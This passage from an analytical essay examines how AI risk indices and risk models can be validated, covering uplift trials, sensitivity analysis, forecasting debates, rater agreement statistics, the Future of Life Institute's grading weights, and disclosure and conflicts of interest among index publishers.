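The partial validation the workshop proposed relies mainly on experiments. In an uplift study, researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI model, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Developers and outside evaluators already run such studies, for example with novice hackers. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the results with a risk model's estimates before using the results in the model, since data that has already shaped a model can't also be used to test it.

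Suppose a risk model assumes that AI help raises a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack from 10% to 30%. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 10 succeed without AI and 18 with it. The gain is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 18, so the assumed gain of 20 points looks too high. If the model multiplies its factors together, replacing 30% with 18% cuts the estimated damage by 40%.

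The trial can't measure other factors, such as how many criminals would attempt the attack, how determined they would be or how defenders would respond. It also tests only the AI models available at the time, and stronger ones may be in use before the results come out. Trials may still become the only source of a baseline, because as more people use AI for everyday work, it will be harder to tell from ordinary records how attackers would do without it.

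No ethical trial could let an AI system actually try to escape human control. Researchers can test only the early steps of an escape or use a simulated setting, which leaves the most important factors untested.

The workshop also proposed checks on a model's internal quality. Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result moves. If doubling a figure barely changes the result, an error in that figure matters little. A related check uses Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs according to how much each contributes. If the same inputs rank as most important when different groups of experts supply the estimates, the model is stable, though it can still be wrong. These checks show where better evidence would be most valuable.

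### Should an untestable index be a number?

Even after these tests, the probability of the catastrophe itself remains largely untested. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such figures. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or to a reliable theory, and that neither exists for human extinction from AI. The probability is therefore a guess, in their view, and putting a number on it makes it look like a measurement. They also hold that a government owes people reasons when it restricts what they do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, and that a forecast probability such as 3% doesn't count as a reason.

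They add that a good track record wouldn't help, because scoring rules barely penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event. Another does the same, but never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score, an organiser would need on the order of a trillion forecasts from each.

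That figure is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 80,000 questions would be enough. The forecasters disagree only on the 800 or so of those that concern events with a true chance below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such rare events would need about 800 questions. That is a lot for busy experts, but it means that a habit of exaggerating small risks can be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim. Their other objection still holds, because the 800 questions would be about ordinary events such as bank failures, and accuracy on those might not carry over to AI.

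Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus when she wrote her reply, argues that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones, as when they call a risk "negligible". Numbers let two people see how much they disagree and what would narrow the disagreement. They also make changes in a forecast visible. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers and politicians variously said that an invasion was unlikely, was a "distinct possibility" or would not happen. Meanwhile, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February.

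That example shows that numbers are useful for a question that resolved within weeks, on a site with many other resolved questions. It gives weaker support to a figure about 2100. Hickman also suggests distrusting people who dismiss AI as hype if its progress keeps surprising them. That is sensible for judging their views on progress, but the 2022 tournament found no link between accuracy on short-range questions and views on catastrophe.

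Hickman makes the stronger case on whether to publish numbers. Nobody could have found the contradiction in her own example if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat more likely" instead of numbers. A regulator who approves or delays a model also relies on some estimate of the risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare number deserves no authority. A publisher that can't give reasons for its number, or name anything that would change it, would do better to publish its evidence without a number.

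How accurate an index's estimate must be depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues note that the same model can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. Suppose an index puts a risk at 5%, and estimates that one safeguard would lower it to 3% and another to 4%. If every figure is ten times too high, the first safeguard is still the better choice. But a regulator who used the index to enforce a 1% limit would block an AI model whose true risk, 0.5%, was within that limit.

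## Would other raters or weights change the result, and can outsiders find out?

A regulator who blocks models above a risk limit also needs to know whether a different, equally qualified panel would have put the model on the same side of that limit. Without waiting for any outcome, the index's publisher can investigate this by measuring how far its raters agree and recalculating the index with different choices, such as other weights. Outsiders can do the same only if they can see enough of the raters' answers.

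### Measuring agreement

An average hides how much raters disagree. Suppose two panels of three reviewers each score three companies from 0 to 10:

| Company | First panel | Second panel | Average in both panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 |
| Birch | 6, 5, 4 | 7, 5, 3 | 5 |
| Cedar | 7, 8, 6 | 7, 9, 5 | 7 |

Both panels would publish the same index. The intraclass correlation tells them apart. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between companies, as opposed to differences between reviewers of the same company. In its simplest form:

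ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

Here k is the number of reviewers per company, W is the average variance of the scores within a company, and B is k times the variance of the company averages. B is 12 for both panels, but W is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, so the ICC is 0.79 for the first panel and 0.40 for the second.

Those figures are for a single reviewer. An index publishes averages, which are more reliable, and their reliability is (B − W) / B. This gives 0.92 and 0.67, roughly the correlation to expect between each panel's averages and those of a new panel of similar people.

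Krippendorff's alpha, a measure from communication research, compares two kinds of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (disagreement within companies) / (disagreement among all scores)

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference between pairs. Alpha is 1 − 2/7.5, or 0.73, for the first panel and 1 − 8/12, or 0.33, for the second. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to look for at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Alpha works even when some scores are missing, so it suits an index whose reviewers each grade only some domains. One version uses only the order of the scores, so it also works for letter grades.

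Both measures fall when the developers are alike. If every developer is about equally unprepared to control advanced AI, alpha may be close to zero even if no two reviewers differ by more than one grade. So a publisher should also report the typical gap between reviewers.

Agreement is also weak evidence if raters have seen one another's work. For the baseline figures in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI asked one expert to review each finished risk model, and it acknowledges that seeing the figures may have biased the reviewers towards them. IMD says that combining assessments works especially well when assessors work independently. If the experts behind its clock work independently, IMD already has the data it needs to measure their agreement.

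Test-retest reliability measures whether the same raters give the same answers when they see the same evidence again, preferably after they have forgotten their first answers. Suppose a reviewer's grade for one file varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.4, a little more than the step from C to C+. If four reviewers grade each of six domains and their grades vary independently, a company's overall score would still have a standard deviation of about 0.08.

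In the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI went from a C+ in the Winter 2025 edition to a C in Summer 2026, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 short of a C+. Its practices may have got worse, or the reviewers may have been slightly stricter. The institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer, Robert Trager. Regrading a few evidence sheets from the previous edition would help separate these explanations.

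The rounds of a Delphi study can't serve as a retest. Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time, and showed experts how others had answered. An unchanged answer may therefore reflect a stable opinion or a wish to finish the survey.

### What a consensus rule establishes

Some panels declare a consensus instead of reporting a reliability measure. In the Delphi study, experts used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Their supplement sets the second threshold at 50%, and their chart captions give only the first condition. A rating that meets the first condition and has 55% of answers on the median would be a consensus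 under the 50% threshold but not the 60% one.

On its own, the first condition is a weak test in the middle of the scale. If the median is 3, answers of 2, 3 and 4 all count as agreement, although they range from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable. A panel that split 30%, 40% and 30% among those answers would pass easily.

The second condition would catch that split, but it is easier to meet at the ends of the scale. If the median is 5, at least about half of the answers must be 5, because there is nothing higher. Suppose two panels have equally varied opinions, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. One panel's opinions centre on 3 and the other's on 5, and everyone picks the nearest available answer:

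| Centre of opinion | Answers on the median | Answers within one point | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 94% | No |
| 5 | 73% | 97% | Yes |

Saeri and colleagues found consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They concluded that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. That may be true, but the consensus rule could produce part of the difference by itself.

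A consensus also doesn't show that the experts are right, or that they would have agreed without seeing one another's answers. Comparing the first-round answers with those from the third would show how much agreement grew between those rounds.

The study's best-known figures, the probabilities of catastrophe, didn't have to pass any consensus rule, because the researchers considered such rules unsuitable for probability distributions. Instead, they published intervals from bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new panel from the real one, with some members appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average. The 95% interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for the concentration of power. These intervals overlap, so another panel might have ranked the two risks in the opposite order. But bootstrapping covers only panels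 of the same kind of people, so it can't show what a panel of superforecasters would have answered.

### Changing the weights and the formula

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), which deals mainly with country rankings, explains how to test the other choices behind an index. The publisher first lists the choices it could reasonably have made differently, such as which indicators to include, how to fill gaps in the data, and how to weight and combine the scores. It then recalculates the index under many combinations of these choices and reports how far each country's rank moves. Sensitivity analysis traces those movements back to particular choices.

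The Future of Life Institute's letters allow a rough version of this test. Converting the published domain letters back into numbers and changing one choice at a time gives these scores:

| Test | Anthropic | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as in the index | 2.55 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Weights in proportion to the number of indicators | 2.68 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
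| Half of the weight on existential safety | 2.05 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Without current harms | 2.52 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Without governance | 2.46 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Lowest domain only | 1.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No set of weights on the domain grades can reverse the order at the top of the ranking. Anthropic's grades equal or beat OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's equal or beat Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's beat Meta's. Under the lowest-domain rule, however, Anthropic and OpenAI tie on D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six companies get an F.

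xAI got an F for current harms and moves from seventh to fifth if the index leaves that domain out. A critic might want to drop or at least change the domain because it relies heavily on benchmarks. The institute itself says that relying on them probably understates the extent of harm.

Equal weights also don't give the domains equal influence on the ranking. Existential safety grades run only from F to D+, a range of 1.3 points, while governance grades run from F to B, a range of 3. Existential safety therefore accounts for 9% of the gap between Anthropic, ranked first, and Mistral, ranked last, while governance accounts for 21%. When every company does badly in a domain, that domain lowers all the scores but hardly affects who comes first.

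Individual indicators could also affect the result. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Someone who thinks this measures a policy position rather than openness can't recalculate the grade without it, because reviewers grade whole domains, not individual indicators.

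In a sensitivity analysis of its own risk models, SaferAI measured how much the distribution of total damage would change if one factor were known, such as the number of attackers or the chance that an attack succeeds. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty in any of the nine scenarios, so better data on any one factor would only partly reduce it.

Breaking results down in this way can also expose mistakes and show readers their causes, which they would have to guess from the total alone. In two of the scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the total risk appeared lower with current AI than without AI. The researchers traced part of this odd result to the AI-simulated experts, whose ranges were often much narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline. Those ranges left out some of the very high values, which lowered the average.

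### What the letters hide

Averaging a company's domain letters doesn't reproduce its published score. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55, but the Future of Life Institute reports 2.66. The published score is above the letter average for all nine companies, probably because the institute averages the unrounded domain scores and rounds the domain letters down, as it seems to do with the overall letters.

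If the institute had rounded each domain score to the nearest letter grade, Meta's average could be at most 1.26, but its published score is 1.32. Z.ai's average could be at most 0.82, but its published score is 0.88.

Rounding down can also explain a puzzle near the bottom of the ranking. Alibaba Cloud's letters equal Z.ai's in five domains and beat them in governance, yet Z.ai ranks higher, by 0.88 to 0.87. If letters always round down, an F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Scores like these would produce the published result:

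| | Risk assessment | Governance | Other four domains in total | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.6 (F) | 0.5 (F) | 4.2 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.3 (F) | 0.7 (D-) | 4.2 | 0.87 |

Z.ai's lead in risk assessment is larger than Alibaba Cloud's lead in governance, but the letter grades show only Alibaba Cloud's lead. The two companies are effectively tied. If four reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer raising a single grade from D- to D would raise a company's overall score by 0.0125, which might be enough to reverse their order.

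The institute's report says that OpenAI leads in risk assessment, although it and Anthropic both have a C+ in that domain. OpenAI's lead there must be smaller than 0.4, the distance from a C+ to a B-. If the other five domains kept equal weights, risk assessment would therefore need at least 57% of the total weight for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic at the top of the ranking.

Other tests can't be resolved because the domain scores are published without enough decimal places. If the current harms domain were removed, xAI would have between 3.2 and 3.9 points from the remaining five domains, Z.ai between 3.3 and 3.6, and Alibaba Cloud between 3.2 and 3.5. xAI might therefore rise to fifth, as the letter grades suggest, or stay seventh. Publishing the domain scores to two decimal places would settle this.

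Domain scores still wouldn't show how reliable the reviewers are. A domain score of 2.0 could come from two reviewers who both gave a C, or from one who gave a B+ and one who gave a D-. Outsiders need the confidential individual grades to calculate alpha or to see how the scores change when one reviewer drops out.

Outsiders could also give the institute's published evidence sheets to seven other experts. A reviewer who covered everything would give 54 grades, which would take a lot of reading but is feasible. If the second panel's ranking were similar, readers could be more confident that the result doesn't depend on who sat on the first panel.

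### What four publishers disclose

Whether outsiders can run such checks depends on what each publisher releases:

| | IMD | Future of Life Institute | Saeri and colleagues | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | Unnamed | All seven named | Many named; some chose anonymity | Nine experts; recruitment described |
| Question wording | Unpublished | Indicator definitions and grading sheets | Scenarios, definitions and severity scale | Form of the questions |
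| Evidence | Types of source; articles on recent events | Evidence sheets and companies' survey answers | Excerpts from experts' reasons | Baseline sources described; one example model |
| Individual answers | Unpublished | Confidential | Aggregated in the paper; study data online | Spread described; experts' reasons promised separately |
| Weights | Unpublished | Equal for domains; reviewers' choice within them | Equal for everyone who rated a risk | Equal for all experts |
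| Formula | Unpublished | Average of domain averages | Mean | Simulation method published |
| Conflicts of interest | Impossible to check for unnamed experts | Says it chose reviewers without conflicts | None declared by core team; possible among panellists | Authors' affiliations and some funding |
| Changes of method | None published since launch | New indicators, reviewer and survey questions listed | Change to the scale after pilot tests explained | Limits of this first attempt listed |

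IMD's clock is the only one of the four that outsiders can't even try to reproduce.

### Conflicts of interest

Publishing names lets readers look for connections that a general statement would miss. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two co-authors work at the bank, which readers can see only because the paper lists everyone's affiliation. Nine panellists worked for leading AI companies. Nine people are unlikely to move the average far on a panel this large, but one such person could on a panel of seven.

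Names also let readers see where projects overlap. Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's cyber study, also co-authored the Delphi study. SaferAI publishes its own ratings of companies' safety frameworks, and it supplied the indicators and underlying evidence for that domain of the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, but any gap in SaferAI's evidence could affect both sets of ratings, so agreement between them is weaker support than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

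The institute says it chose reviewers partly because they had no conflicts of interest. Its latest survey asks companies for more detail than this about their ties to each outside evaluator, covering money, governance and commercial dependence. The institute could publish the same information about each of its own reviewers.

Strong opinions are harder to deal with. One reviewer runs a campaign for AI regulation, and another initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Excluding everyone with a public position would remove much of the relevant expertise, so it is more practical to choose reviewers with different positions and report whether their grades differ.

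Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a stricter separation for risk models, so that no organisation would provide services to a developer and later audit it. The paper also suggests research on assigning evaluators at random, which would stop developers from choosing the most sympathetic ones.

### Candour, pressure and dangerous detail

The best argument for keeping individual grades secret is that reviewers may soften grades published under their names. Several of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers are machine-learning professors, and AI companies can offer academics funding and early access to models. The institute gives companies credit for such support. A professor who wants to keep that access might hesitate to publicly give a company an F. Campaigners could also press a reviewer who gives a company a B to grade more harshly.

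Secrecy also protects careless or biased reviewers, though, and outsiders can still put pressure on a panel whose members have to agree on one text. Workshop participants pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where consensus rules let governments press for cautious wording. According to Jackson and colleagues, its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate is changing. Outsiders have less to negotiate over when panel members answer separately and in private, and their answers are averaged afterwards.

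Publishing grades without names would address most of the concern about candour. Readers could still calculate alpha, recalculate the result without each reviewer in turn, and see whether one reviewer is consistently strict. But the panel's seven members are publicly named, so leaving names off the grades would give them little anonymity. If only two reviewers graded governance, and one is known for harsh views on corporate power, readers will guess who gave which grades.

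Averages can also reveal how an individual reviewer graded. Suppose four reviewers give a company an average of 2.0 in one domain, and the publisher adds that the average would be 2.33 without the newest member. The four grades add up to 8 and the three without the newcomer's add up to 7, so the newcomer gave a 1, which is a D. A publisher testing the effect of a new member should therefore report only how far the ranks moved, or the largest change from dropping any one reviewer.

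One remedy is to give reviewers new random labels in each domain. Readers could then measure agreement within a domain, but they couldn't follow a strict reviewer from one domain to the next. The publisher could let an independent statistician use the full data to compare reviewers across domains and publish the result. It could also release the grades a year later, when companies have less reason to care about them.

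The third reason for secrecy, that some details are dangerous to publish, applies to some indices much more than others. A grade for a company's whistleblowing policy doesn't help an attacker. A risk model that gives the chance of success at each step of a biological attack, with and without AI, might show a terrorist where to get help, though it could also show defenders which step to block.

For such models, Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different audiences get different amounts of detail. Workshop participants supported publishing general findings widely and giving detailed scenarios and figures only to trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure is often more useful to share than its exact values, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. They also suggested legal protection for those who disclose a risk before a defence exists,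 since a developer that expects a lawsuit may not disclose the risk.

Outsiders who see only the model's structure can look for missing routes to harm or steps counted twice, but they can't recalculate the total without the figures. Another body could rerun the model for them with other experts' estimates and other assumptions, and publish how far the result moved without publishing the inputs. Readers would have to trust that body, so it should be independent of both the publisher and the developers.

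These concerns don't justify hiding weights or a formula. IMD could publish how it converts its assessments of sophistication, autonomy and execution into minutes without exposing any expert's answer or helping any attacker.
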